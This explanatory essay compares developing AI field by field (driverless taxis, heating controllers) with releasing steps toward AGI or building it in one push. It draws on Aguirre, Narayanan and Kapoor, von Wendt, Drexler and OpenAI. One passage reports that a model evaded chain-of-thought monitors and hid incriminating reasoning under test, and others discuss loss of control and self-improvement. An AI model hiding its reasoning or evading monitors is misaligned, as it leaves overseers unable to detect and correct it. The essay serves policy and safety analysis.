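# Developing AI in stages, from assistants to self-running vehicles, homes and cities, or in a single push to general intelligence

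## What the choice is between

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) can build a system for a single field, such as driving or home heating, show that it works there, and then move on to another field. Or they can first try to build one system that handles nearly any mental work, and then apply it to driving, heating and other fields. Some developers combine the two by aiming for the general system but releasing what they have built so far. Engineers, company founders and policy writers disagree about which approach is safest and which are feasible.

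Waymo and Safe Superintelligence represent the two extremes. Waymo, the driverless-taxi firm owned by Google's parent company, opens its service one city at a time, and its cars only drive. Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI, announced Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 (Hetzner, 2024). The laboratory advertises "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning an AI far beyond human ability. Two years later it had no product on the market and had given no public demonstration, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026). People in earlier cities have ridden in Waymo's cars and complained about them by the time the service reaches a new city, whereas Safe Superintelligence plans to give the public its first contact with the work only once it is finished.

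Narrow AI is a system built for one kind of task or setting, such as Waymo's car, which drives in mapped cities. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) says one practical sign of a narrow system is that it needs retraining before it can take on a new task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means a system that can do most cognitive work about as well as people, but writers define it more strictly in different ways. Aguirre, a physicist who argues against building AGI, reserves "full" AGI for a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts and can also learn new ones. No single person meets that standard. His lowest grade, "weak" AGI, already included the advanced language models of early 2025. He also mentions leaked documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI, for the purposes of their contract, as AI that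 earns OpenAI $100 billion. A claim that AGI is close or has arrived means little unless the speaker says which definition they are using.

Autonomy is a separate matter. It is how far a system acts without a person approving or watching each action. A system doesn't need to be very intelligent to be highly autonomous, since even a wall thermostat can run a boiler for years with nobody watching.

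Aguirre builds his argument on this kind of separation, distinguishing autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of tasks) and intelligence (competence at those tasks). He finds existing systems that are high on one and low on the others. A bot that bids in online auctions acts alone but is narrow and not especially capable. A small language model can talk about almost anything, but does so rather poorly and takes no action. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, is superb at the board game Go but can do nothing else. Other systems combine two of the properties. A self-driving car is autonomous and competent but narrow, while a strong question-answering system that never acts is competent and general but passive. Aguirre suggests that most people use "AGI" to mean a system high on all three, a combination that only humans have at present.

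*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) turns a similar idea into numbers, grading systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, generality, the complexity of the goals they can pursue, and "efficacy", or how much they can change in their surroundings. Waymo's car gets 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality. ChatGPT-3.5, an early version of OpenAI's chatbot, gets 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality, and AlphaGo gets 3 and 1. These grades are Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own judgements, made against a written description of each level, so a one-point gap should not carry much weight. Still, it would be hard to dispute the main result, that the car acts more independently than the chatbot but handles a much narrower range of tasks.

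Aguirre acknowledges that greatly increasing any one of his three properties tends to raise the others, and that it may prove difficult to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. The three properties are clearly separable in the systems he lists. It is less certain that they remain separable near the top of the scale, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to have two of them without the third.

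### Aim and route

Talk of "developing AI in stages" usually combines two questions, whether to aim for AGI or something short of it, and whether to get there in steps or all at once. DeepMind's mission, which Aguirre quotes, shows how easily the two are confused. The laboratory set out "to solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else". This states an aim but leaves the route open. It sounds like a plan to finish AGI first and apply it later, yet Google has released a series of general-purpose models under the name Gemini. Either aim can be paired with either route, which gives four combinations.

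| | In steps | At once |
|---|---|---|
| **Something short of AGI** | Waymo's taxi service, opened city by city | Driverless airport shuttles on enclosed tracks |
| **AGI or beyond** | OpenAI, which releases intermediate models on the way | Safe Superintelligence, by its stated plan |

The airport shuttles are only a loose example of automation introduced at once, since the operator will have tested them before letting anyone board. "At once" here means only that passengers never ride in a half-automated version. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering association's standard vocabulary for automated driving, notes that vehicles of this sort have existed for many decades. They follow a fixed course, barriers keep everything else out, and the weather hardly affects them. Because so little unexpected can happen, an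 operator can open such a line with no driver on the first day.

The entry for Safe Superintelligence is based on the company's declared plans, which could change. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported in August 2026 that one of the company's investors was saying a first language model would come within days. If the company sells an early model and continues towards superintelligence, it belongs one cell to the left, even if its website says otherwise.

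Three of the four cells correspond to positions that people defend as a course for AI as a whole. Domain-by-domain development means building autonomous systems for one field after another without aiming at AGI. Stepwise release toward AGI means aiming at AGI while releasing each intermediate system, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment. The single push means working directly on AGI or superintelligence and leaving applications until later. The shuttle cell has no comparable school of thought behind it, because launching a finished narrow product is a decision about that product rather than about AI as a whole. A firm that launched a finished shuttle, then a finished heating system, then a finished traffic controller would be developing AI domain by domain, whatever it did within each domain.

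Domain-by-domain development and stepwise release both proceed gradually, but only stepwise release aims at AGI. The single push has the same aim but does not proceed in steps. Evidence that gradual steps work therefore doesn't settle whether to build AGI. If the record of driverless taxis showed that small steps are an excellent way to find faults, that would favour steps, but it would not show that anyone should stop short of AGI, because OpenAI can cite the same record for stepwise release. Similarly, an argument that AGI would be uncontrollable is a reason to choose another aim, but it doesn't settle how gradually a city should introduce driverless buses.

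Refusing AGI, as in the upper row, does not limit a developer to narrow AI such as self-driving cars. Aguirre wants what he calls "Tool AI", which includes general systems of roughly human ability, provided that people keep guaranteed control over them. He objects to the combination of high autonomy, high generality and very high intelligence.

### What a stage can limit

Developing AI in stages requires a rule for when to start the next stage. A stage gate is a condition that a system must meet before it gets more freedom, a larger area or more users. Aguirre uses "the Gates" differently, to mean barriers to AGI and superintelligence that he thinks should stay shut, at least until people understand such systems far better. His proposal for tiered licences is closer to a stage gate. Developers of weaker systems would only have to notify a regulator, and the requirements would rise with capability,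 until developers of the strongest systems had to provide quantitative guarantees of safety and control before they began building. He defines a guarantee as a figure for how likely some event is, plus a reason to trust the figure. Many conditions that developers call gates would not meet that standard.

A gate between stages makes sense only if the developer is holding something back until the system passes it. A stage can limit five things: what the system can do, how much it decides alone, where it works, who is exposed to it, and whether its mistakes can be undone. Much of the restriction comes from the last three, which are easy to forget in discussions of clever software. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade efficacy by combining the size of a system's effects with the kind of environment it acts in. They sort environments by how lasting the changes are, whether anyone can reverse them, and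 what they mean for others. On their grid, a system with small effects in the physical world scores 3, the same as a system with considerably larger effects that can act only through people.

The maker of a home heating controller that learns when people are in and how fast the house loses warmth can separately limit what it can do, how much it decides alone, and where it works. For the first winter, the maker might let it only switch the boiler on and off, within a range of 16 to 21 degrees Celsius, and leave changing the water temperature or buying electricity when the price drops until later. The controller might propose tomorrow's schedule for the householder to approve, follow its own schedule and send a report, or follow it without reporting. The maker could begin with well-insulated flats in a mild autumn, then add draughty houses, then January. Limits on where it works should cover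 weather as well as geography, because good results in October are little evidence of how the controller will handle frost.

The maker might first test the system on its own staff, then on volunteers who are healthy adults and can put on a jumper if the heating fails. Homes with a newborn baby or someone aged 85 would come much later. The number of homes also matters. A fault that leaves one flat cold is a nuisance, but if it affects 200,000 homes on the same evening and their heating all restarts at the same moment, it becomes a problem for the electricity grid. No trial in a single flat could have revealed that problem.

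Some mistakes are also harder to reverse than others. If the house sits at 14 degrees for an hour, somebody can turn a dial. If a pipe freezes and bursts while the family is on holiday, it ruins the floor, and no software update will repair that. But the maker can fit a cheap mechanical thermostat that fires the boiler at 8 degrees regardless of what the controller does. This would prevent most burst pipes without improving the controller. Of the five limits, this is perhaps the one where ordinary engineering helps most.

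A stage is a setting on all five, and the gate at the end of it might require one full winter in 300 volunteer homes, with no occupied room below 16 degrees for more than an hour and the backup thermostat firing no more than twice. If the controller passes, the maker loosens a limit, preferably one at a time. If a maker adds electricity buying, drops the householder's approval and opens sales in northern Norway in the same month, and houses then go cold, it will be hard to tell which change caused it. Limits can also shift without anyone deciding to shift them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that one underlying model can have very different profiles depending on its surroundings and the tools attached to it. A controller that passed its gate as a boiler switch is, for safety purposes, a different system once an update connects it to the front-door lock.

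### The levels of driving automation

The best-known scale of this type is for driving. SAE International first issued it in 2014, and it runs from 0 to 5. Its central idea is the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and hours in which a driving system may operate.

| Level | Name | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | At most warns or intervenes for a moment | Drives |
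| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Partial | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, ready to take over at once |
| 3 | Conditional | Does all the driving within its domain | Need not watch, but must take over on request |
| 4 | High | Does all the driving within its domain and, if something fails, reaches a safe stop unaided | Rides as a passenger |
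| 5 | Full | Does the same wherever a typical skilled driver could drive | Rides as a passenger |

SAE International's levels describe how a person and a system divide the work of driving. The standard specifies that the numbers imply no ranking by merit or sophistication and no order of deployment. The 2014 summary sheet, SAE International's *Automated Driving*, had already ruled out any "particular order of market introduction". People still often read the table as a series of steps that the industry must take in order, and SAE's own wording has not always helped, since the same sheet also offered distinctions "for a step-wise progression through the levels".

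The airport shuttle shows why the ladder is a poor picture. It operates at Level 4, yet SAE International considers it technically easier to build than a Level 3 system that has to cope with open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather. Most of the difficulty comes from the domain, which the level number barely reflects. The standard acknowledges that the division of work and the operating conditions are independent, and that it combines them into a single scale for simplicity. Of the five limits, the SAE levels mainly record how much the system decides alone. They only crudely record where it works, by separating Level 5 from the levels with a restricted domain, and they don't cover who is exposed or whether mistakes can be undone.

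The levels also apply to features rather than whole cars, so one vehicle can offer a Level 2 feature on the motorway and a Level 4 feature in a car park. Each feature's level depends on what its designers intend. SAE International therefore classes a Level 4 system as Level 4 even when a company tests it with a driver at the wheel, ready to take over. Removing that driver is among the largest steps a robotaxi company takes, but it doesn't change the SAE level.

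## The case for building domain by domain, without aiming at AGI

A developer may build for one field after another because they fear AGI, or because they believe it matters less than fitting AI to hospitals, roads and offices. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, take the second view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and argue that people can keep control of it without technical breakthroughs or drastic new policies. They don't ask anyone to stop building general models, but their argument favours the domain-by-domain path because they locate most of the difficulty, and most of the opportunity for control, inside the domains.

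### Slow spread and control in use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the progress of a technology into stages that run at different speeds. Invention is developing new methods, such as large language models, and innovation is making products from them. Adoption is deciding to use a product, and diffusion is its wider spread through society. In an example from Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion comes when law firms take up the tool en masse. A laboratory can finish the invention stage in months and still have almost no influence over diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, cites air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century equipment even though the drawbacks of the delay are plain.

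Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes do serious harm. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes and disputes a passage in which Narayanan and Kapoor describe about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most of the organisations involved still use decades-old statistical methods because they can understand them. The software company Epic sold hospitals a more ambitious tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

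Driving is their other example. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software could drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data, but the process took over two decades because nobody could safely make each round much larger than the one before. The British magazine Prospect, drawing on their work, gives another reason, that unusual situations kept turning up on the road.

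If AI's benefits and harms arise mainly when people use it, then people can control it at the point of use. Narayanan and Kapoor favour audits before and during use, monitoring that calls in a person when something looks wrong, and the old security principle of giving a program no more access than it needs. Their model is the defence against phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords. That defence relies on mail filters, browser warnings and staff training, rather than on word processors that refuse to write deceptive letters. The backup thermostat in the home-heating example is the same kind of control.

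The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts a rapid leap to superintelligence, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor studied the wrong adopters. It argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads and that the most cautious ones matter little. A hospital may take months to approve a sepsis tool, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a survey in which use of AI among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in one year.

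Narayanan and Kapoor partly anticipated this objection. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. A doctor who has once asked a chatbot about a treatment plan is still far from letting it manage patients' care. These figures are from 2024 and 2025 and probably understate present use, but the distinction between trying a tool and relying on it still holds. The objection is stronger against their account of safety, because a stage gate on sepsis software gives no protection if doctors get their advice from a general chatbot that never passed through it.

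AI laboratories are an even harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor. The AI Futures Project expects these firms to be the first to adopt their own models, with little regulation in the way, and to use them for recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which is then better at that research. The firms can do this without launching a product or waiting for a slow hospital committee. The guide replies that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so improving its design cannot remove them. This is convincing for drug trials and road tests, which take time however clever the designer is, but less so for software research, where an experiment may need only computers. In 2026, Narayanan conceded some points about self-improvement.

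### Why AGI might not be a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that reaching AGI would not be a milestone, contrasting it with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a goal that anyone could recognise, because a bomb either explodes or it doesn't, and using the bomb had immediate consequences. Researchers have no agreed threshold for AGI, and a system that crossed one would still have to pass through product design, staff training, reorganisation and law before it changed the economy. Annual growth averaged below 3% even during the Industrial Revolution, which was extraordinary because the growth continued for decades.

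Narayanan and Kapoor ask the reader to imagine a much better version of o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025 that could search the web and run code as part of its reasoning. The improved version always finds the right page and picks the right tool. It would meet some published definitions of AGI, but it still could not learn a new skill on the job without its developer retraining it, and it would probably fail at many real tasks. If its developer announced that it was AGI, businesses and regulators would have no particular reason to act differently right away. People care about AGI because of its expected effects, but any definition has to refer to properties of the system. The effects depend heavily on the permissions, products and institutions around the system, so Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that only hindsight could show whether a given model had been transformative.

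Advocates of building domain by domain distinguish capability from power. A system may plan very well and still be unable to move money or open a valve, because nobody has given it the access to do so. They also doubt that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting lead, since hundreds of thousands of specialists work in private firms and the relevant knowledge soon spreads to other countries.

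This is a good argument against treating a company's announcement as an event, but a weaker one for thinking the underlying capability is unimportant. The AI Futures Project accepts that progress has no sudden jump, but points out that a continuous slope can still be dangerously steep, like the face of Mount Everest. A forum post, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, raises a different objection. It cites an interview in which Narayanan described a fairly near future where chief executives could defer to AI on most big company decisions. The post's author finds it hard to call such systems normal, since they would seem to think about as generally as people do. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the executive still decides whether to defer, but if most executives do defer, their answer depends heavily on that remaining choice.

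### Tools that lack one property

Anthony Aguirre expects AGI to be important and would therefore stop short of it. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he sorts Tool AI by how many of three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) a system combines. He is most relaxed about systems that are high on only one. Systems that combine two are more useful and more dangerous, and take serious effort to manage. He would stop before systems that combine all three, and would want enormous care with anything close to that. This would still allow clever systems that answer questions without acting, and narrow systems that exceed any human at one job.

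Aguirre thinks people would lose "surprisingly little" by not building AGI. Many of the most capable systems, such as those that recognise speech or model scientific data, are already narrow. Physics and medicine already have human experts, who could work much faster with better tools. He admits that cures for some diseases would arrive later, and counts this as a real loss. But losing control of a superintelligence may be irreversible, unlike a decision to wait. If AGI turns out to offer something that tools never could, people can build it once they know how to do so safely, and nearly everyone would still benefit.

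He would also let developers combine tools. A hospital might use one model to read scans, another to search the medical literature, and ordinary software to check doses, with a doctor approving each treatment. The combined system would be general and highly capable, though no component would be close to AGI. Staff could also inspect what passed between components.

Aguirre would keep people in charge of the important decisions and require a numerical guarantee for whatever the system does alone. The strongest kind of guarantee is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program has some property, such as that a person can always shut it down. Programmers can do this today for short programs and simple properties, and Aguirre hopes AI will help extend it to much larger programs. He also assumes caps on the computing power used in training, backed by security mechanisms built into the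 chips. Powerful models would face strict limits on public release, because users can remove a model's safeguards once they have a copy. Governments would pay for much of this in what he calls an Apollo project for controllable AI, rather than a Manhattan Project for AGI.

An owner could easily cross the line, as the hospital example shows. The managers might find that doctors approve 99% of the proposed treatments, and decide to let the system approve its own on the night shift. The composite would then have a good deal of all three properties, although no engineer had changed any component. Autonomy is usually the easiest of the three to add. Even if the off switch is proven to work, a tired manager may not use it. His proposed limits would therefore have to apply to the people who deploy a system as well as to the program, which brings him closer to Narayanan and Kapoor.

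He answers the question of whether people can manage powerful tools with "a clear...maybe", and lists chemical weapons, impersonation, job losses and manipulation among the dangers. But he thought tools comparable with the best systems of early 2025 were probably manageable, and developers have since gone well past those.

### Adding up the narrow systems

Karl von Wendt, who supports a moratorium on AGI, tries to show that people would be better off giving it up even if nobody ever learns to make it safe. He compares three quantities: the value of an AGI that shares human goals, the value of one that doesn't, and the combined value of all the narrow systems people could build instead. He grants that the first is the largest, since a superintelligence could do everything the narrow systems can and probably much more. But he suspects that no one can prove a self-improving AGI safe, even in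 theory. Its expected value would then become hugely negative past some level of intelligence, so AGI would be useful only up to that level. Narrow systems can keep adding value beyond that point, because each is superhuman at its own job and none has to plan for the world as a whole.

Von Wendt gives the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which he considers more valuable to humanity than language models. AlphaFold does not need a general model of the world that includes itself, so he sees no way for it to start seeking power or protecting itself. He also argues that a visitor from the seventeenth century would find the modern world magical, even though its technology is specialised and no single machine flies, cooks and does the laundry.

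Some invented numbers make the comparison easier to follow. Let the combined narrow systems be worth 40, a safe AGI 100, and an unsafe one −1,000. If p is the probability that an AGI turns out safe, building it is the better choice only when

100p − 1,000(1 − p) > 40,

which requires p to be above about 0.945. A person could think safety quite likely, say 80%, and still do better with narrow systems. The result depends mostly on how bad the worst case is, and very little on whether the narrow systems are worth 40 or 60.

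Von Wendt concedes that the narrow path isn't safe either. Specialised AI could help someone develop weapons of mass destruction or run a surveillance state, and a military could deliberately train a narrow system to seek power. Narrow systems that interact might come to behave like an AGI, or make the world too complicated for anyone to understand. Building them all may also cost more than building one AGI that does the rest of the work. If the narrow path carried a 5% chance of the same −1,000 catastrophe, its expected value in the example would drop from 40 to −12. It would still beat AGI unless p exceeded about 0.9, but it would be worse than doing nothing. The comparison therefore supports narrow AI only if it comes with the safety rules and regulation that von Wendt also calls for.

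It also treats humanity as a single decision-maker. A company that gives up AGI does not secure the 40, because a rival may build AGI anyway and expose everyone to the −1,000. A world government could use von Wendt's sum to decide between the options, but a single firm would first need some assurance that other firms would also give up AGI. This is presumably why he wants a moratorium rather than just advising developers to choose better projects.

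### Services instead of an agent

Von Wendt accepts that narrow systems would fall short of a superintelligence. K. Eric Drexler, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that they need not. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a part. One of the services would develop new services. If a customer needed something that no existing system could do, this service would work out the requirements, build a system, test it and later upgrade it. In this way the collection could eventually cover every task an AGI could perform, at a superintelligent level.

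Drexler argues that AI research consists of many separate jobs, including designing training methods, writing benchmarks and searching for better model structures. None of them requires competence at everything, so developers can automate them one at a time. As they do, better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, and the feedback runs through the whole research system without any one machine rewriting itself. He thinks this is an easier way to very rapid progress than building a self-modifying agent, because it extends what engineers already do.

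The finished services would not contain the systems that built them. A translation system might need superhuman knowledge of law and geology to translate well, but each job starts with a text and ends with its translation. Optimising the system for quality and low cost would push it to use its computing only for translation. Developers could also limit the information a service receives, reset it between jobs, and have independently built systems criticise its output. Drexler applies the same approach to curing cancer, a common example of a goal that a single powerful agent might pursue by kidnapping test subjects. In his version, different systems would model cells, run experiments and compare proposals, while regulators, doctors and patients kept their current roles.

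Drexler's plan avoids an AGI agent but still leads to general capability. He says that "comprehensive" in his phrase "comprehensive AI services" amounts to the same thing as "general" in AGI. His work offers little support for stopping at driverless taxis and heating controllers.

The obvious problem is competition, because a firm whose AI services wait for a person at each handover may lose to one that joins them into a single agent and lets it run. Drexler accepts this for what he calls tactical decisions, such as those in missile defence and high-speed trading, which people will hand over because fast reactions matter. He argues that strategic decisions depend more on quality than on speed, and that a system able to make excellent decisions could also present a person with excellent options. The United States, for example, has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, though the strategy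 itself provides for a very fast response. In an emergency, a leader could choose instinctively from a short list of options. Drexler expects senior people to keep their authority, since giving it up would bring growing risks and very little gain.

This argument is persuasive for presidents and boards, but most decisions in an economy fall somewhere between missile interceptions and nuclear strategy. A retailer makes thousands of choices a day about prices, orders and refunds. Each is too small to deserve a manager's attention, but together they largely determine how the business behaves. Competition could push companies to combine services into agents that make these choices, even if every chief executive kept the right to choose the strategy.

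Technology since 2019 fits Drexler's picture only in part. Developers have built single models with a broad range of abilities, which he did not treat as the natural route. But Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a successor to o3 that would play superhuman chess by downloading a chess engine, which would be a general system using a narrow service. Drexler saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and thought that somebody would probably build AGI unless others actively prevented it. He hoped that powerful services would come first and could then provide the security to contain it.

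### Dangerous or merely unimportant

If a water company wanted a general-purpose AI agent to run its pumps, purchasing and repairs, Narayanan and Kapoor would ask which valves the agent could open, who would audit it and when a person would step in. They might let it start if the answers were good. Drexler would split the job among separate services and leave the company's plans to its managers. Aguirre would want a figure for the probability of serious failure, and would refuse outright if the agent was far more capable than people. Von Wendt would prefer a specialised pump controller and no general planner.

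These answers rest on different beliefs about AGI. Aguirre and von Wendt expect people to lose control of it. Drexler agrees that a self-modifying agent could be catastrophic, but considers it unnecessary, and perhaps containable if strong services exist first. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, and call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They expect the economic and social transformation to take decades, whereas Drexler thinks automated research could bring very high capabilities surprisingly soon.

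These beliefs lead to conflicting policies. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology. *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) argues, for example, that licences for training advanced systems would make it hard for small firms and open-source developers to compete with large ones. O'Shaughnessy relied partly on doubts about continued progress that later models have weakened, but his point about licences doesn't depend on those doubts, and it applies directly to Aguirre's tiers. If Aguirre is right about the danger, though, a regulator who waits to see how people use AGI may act too late. Narayanan and Kapoor don't recommend a compromise either. They say in the guide that if their view is mistaken, it is more likely to be completely wrong than slightly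 wrong.

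## The case for releasing in steps on the way to AGI

Aguirre and von Wendt would stop short of AGI because they fear a system that nobody can correct. OpenAI shares some of that fear but would still build AGI. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it defined AGI as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, and judged the benefits too great for a permanent halt to be possible or desirable. It proposed releasing weaker systems along the way, a policy called iterative deployment, so that the world would have more than "one shot to get it right". OpenAI has kept the policy through several changes of emphasis. Its policy staff were still defending it in January 2026, when Frazier and Reslan (2026) discussed whether it had always worked as intended on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare.

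### Three reasons to release early

The most practical reason to release in steps is that use reveals harms that testing misses. OpenAI observed that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which makes it hard to plan for problems before anyone has met them. Testing can also miss rare faults. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 conversations, testers who hold 10,000 have only about a one in ten chance of seeing it. If the public holds ten million a day, the fault turns up about 100 times a day, and some of the users who see it will complain.

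By the same arithmetic, 100 people a day run into the fault until OpenAI fixes it. That is tolerable if the fault produces a rude reply, but terrible if it produces instructions that help somebody spread a disease. OpenAI also has to find out about the fault before it can fix it. A customer who gets a wrong answer about a tax form may report it, but a fraudster who likes the letters the model writes for him will not.

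Releasing in steps also gives society the time it needs to adapt. OpenAI says a gradual transition lets people experience the benefits and drawbacks for themselves, lets governments put regulation in place, and lets everyone work out what they want while the stakes are fairly low. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the car as a precedent. They argued that cars became broadly beneficial only because societies added seatbelts, driving licences, crash tests and traffic laws.

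This argument is more definite in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved security teams access to strong models for defensive work. OpenAI says the aim is to equip trusted defenders before attackers use AI at scale. The defenders have a clear task, finding and repairing flaws, and a rough deadline. Few other kinds of adaptation are so well defined. Nobody knows how long a school system needs to adjust to a new model, and a legislature can easily take longer to pass a law than OpenAI takes to release its next model.

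The remaining reason is that smaller steps leave less unused capability to be released at once. OpenAI is less explicit about this reason, but it follows from the company's 2023 statements that people adjust better in increments and that a slower approach to superintelligence is easier to make safe. If a laboratory kept four generations of a model to itself and then released the fifth, hospitals, employers and criminals would all receive five generations of progress on the same day. People in the field call this unused capability an overhang. Regular releases keep the overhang small for the public, although the laboratory may still be using a stronger model internally.

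These reasons depend on different facts, so a critic has to answer each one separately. What users discover about one model helps with AGI only if AGI resembles that model. Society can adapt only if the steps are far enough apart. A small shock is better than a large one even if neither condition holds, but this reason applies only if somebody can divide the progress into small shocks.

### One point in a series

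The whole argument therefore depends on AI developing gradually. OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) that it used to picture AGI as a single moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now sees the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

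OpenAI also wrote that if that premise were false and AGI were going to arrive as a sudden break, "practicing for the AGI moment is the only thing we can do". Safety lessons would then come from treating present systems with far more caution than their apparent power warrants. Releasing a chatbot and watching people use it would perhaps teach the company very little about the systems that came after it.

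"Continuous" here means both that performance rises in small increments and that whatever keeps one system safe will also work on the next. The first can be true without the second. OpenAI checks its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the working a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, reported that Astra controlled this working better than its predecessor and was less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Astra was only the next model in the series and did better than the previous one on most of OpenAI's safety tests, but it made one of the company's main safety tools less dependable.

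OpenAI calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. In 2023 it also expected that an AGI able to speed up its own development could bring major changes surprisingly quickly, even after a slow start. Altman and Pachocki now believe that within a few years, AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress. Even if progress remained continuous in the mathematical sense, the last few steps could then come within weeks of one another, leaving very little time to learn from any of them.

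The premise also makes it unclear when AGI has arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended a press briefing on GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Describing AGI as an era rather than a moment fits the idea of a series better, but it gives people outside the company no date on which to start being more careful.

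### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI released a model in stages long before it adopted the phrase "iterative deployment". In 2019 it published a smaller version of GPT-2, an early language model, and withheld the full one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, the company was concerned at the time that people might use large language models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. OpenAI later released the full model, and the feared harm did not appear.

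In 2025 OpenAI cited GPT-2 as an example of the "outsized caution" that had followed from its old view of AI progress as discontinuous. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, countered that the gradual release of GPT-2 had itself been iterative deployment, and that many safety experts had welcomed the company's care, given what people knew then, according to The Decoder.

The disagreement affects how OpenAI ought to treat later models. If holding back GPT-2 was a mistake based on a wrong theory, OpenAI should release later models sooner. But if the method was working properly, then holding a model back before there is proof of harm has always been part of it, and a company that stops doing this has changed its policy, even if it still uses the same name for it.

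Brundage seems to be right about the procedure. OpenAI now recommends the same one, which is to publish a weaker version, watch what people do with it and then publish a stronger one. The company may still be right about its own motives, since people can follow a sensible procedure for a poor reason. The harmless outcome doesn't settle the matter, because OpenAI could not have known it in advance.

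Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that critics in 2019 wanted OpenAI to publish the full GPT-2 openly and at once, which makes the caution look more reasonable. A developer can't withdraw a model once thousands of people have copied it onto their own computers, so an open release gives up the ability to undo a mistake, one of the five limits on a stage. A developer that keeps the model on its own machines, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, can restrict it within hours. Mowshowitz would therefore let developers move much faster with closed releases than with open ones.

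### Knowing when to stop

Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions, but disputes the assumption that it will keep working. He thinks several OpenAI releases were plausibly jumps, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, the company's first model to reason at length before answering. He expects the important jumps to come later, when a safety method stops working just as failures become much more dangerous. He argues that the two would probably coincide because greater capability causes both.

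One such jump could come from removing the last person in a process. Suppose an AI agent does nine of the ten steps in an insurance claim almost instantly, and a clerk takes an hour to check the tenth. Doubling the agent's speed on its nine steps would save almost no time. A slightly better model that no longer needs the clerk would save the whole hour, and the insurer could process claims as quickly as its computers allow. Both improvements might look equally small on a test of ability.

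Mowshowitz also argues that anyone who waits for visible harm from an exponentially growing technology will respond too late. If some harm doubled every four months and a regulator took a year to act, the harm would be eight times as large by then. He therefore thinks iterative deployment makes sense only if the developer uses it partly to find out when to stop.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches one. If a model's risks came to outweigh its benefits, OpenAI says it might limit the model to trusted users or a constrained setting, or release something the AI had produced, such as a new technology, while keeping the AI itself inside the company. These are options between releasing everything and releasing nothing. OpenAI has also shown that it will hold a product back. Reuters reported in September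 2026 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned successor to Astra, after internal safety tests.

The thresholds help only with dangers that somebody thought to measure, so a model could become much better at something else without the framework giving any warning. OpenAI also decides for itself whether its safeguards are good enough. In 2023 it thought developers like itself should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and that public standards should guide when to stop a training run or withdraw a model. Those proposals would answer Mowshowitz better than a threshold the company both writes and applies.

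### Whether each release brings the next one closer

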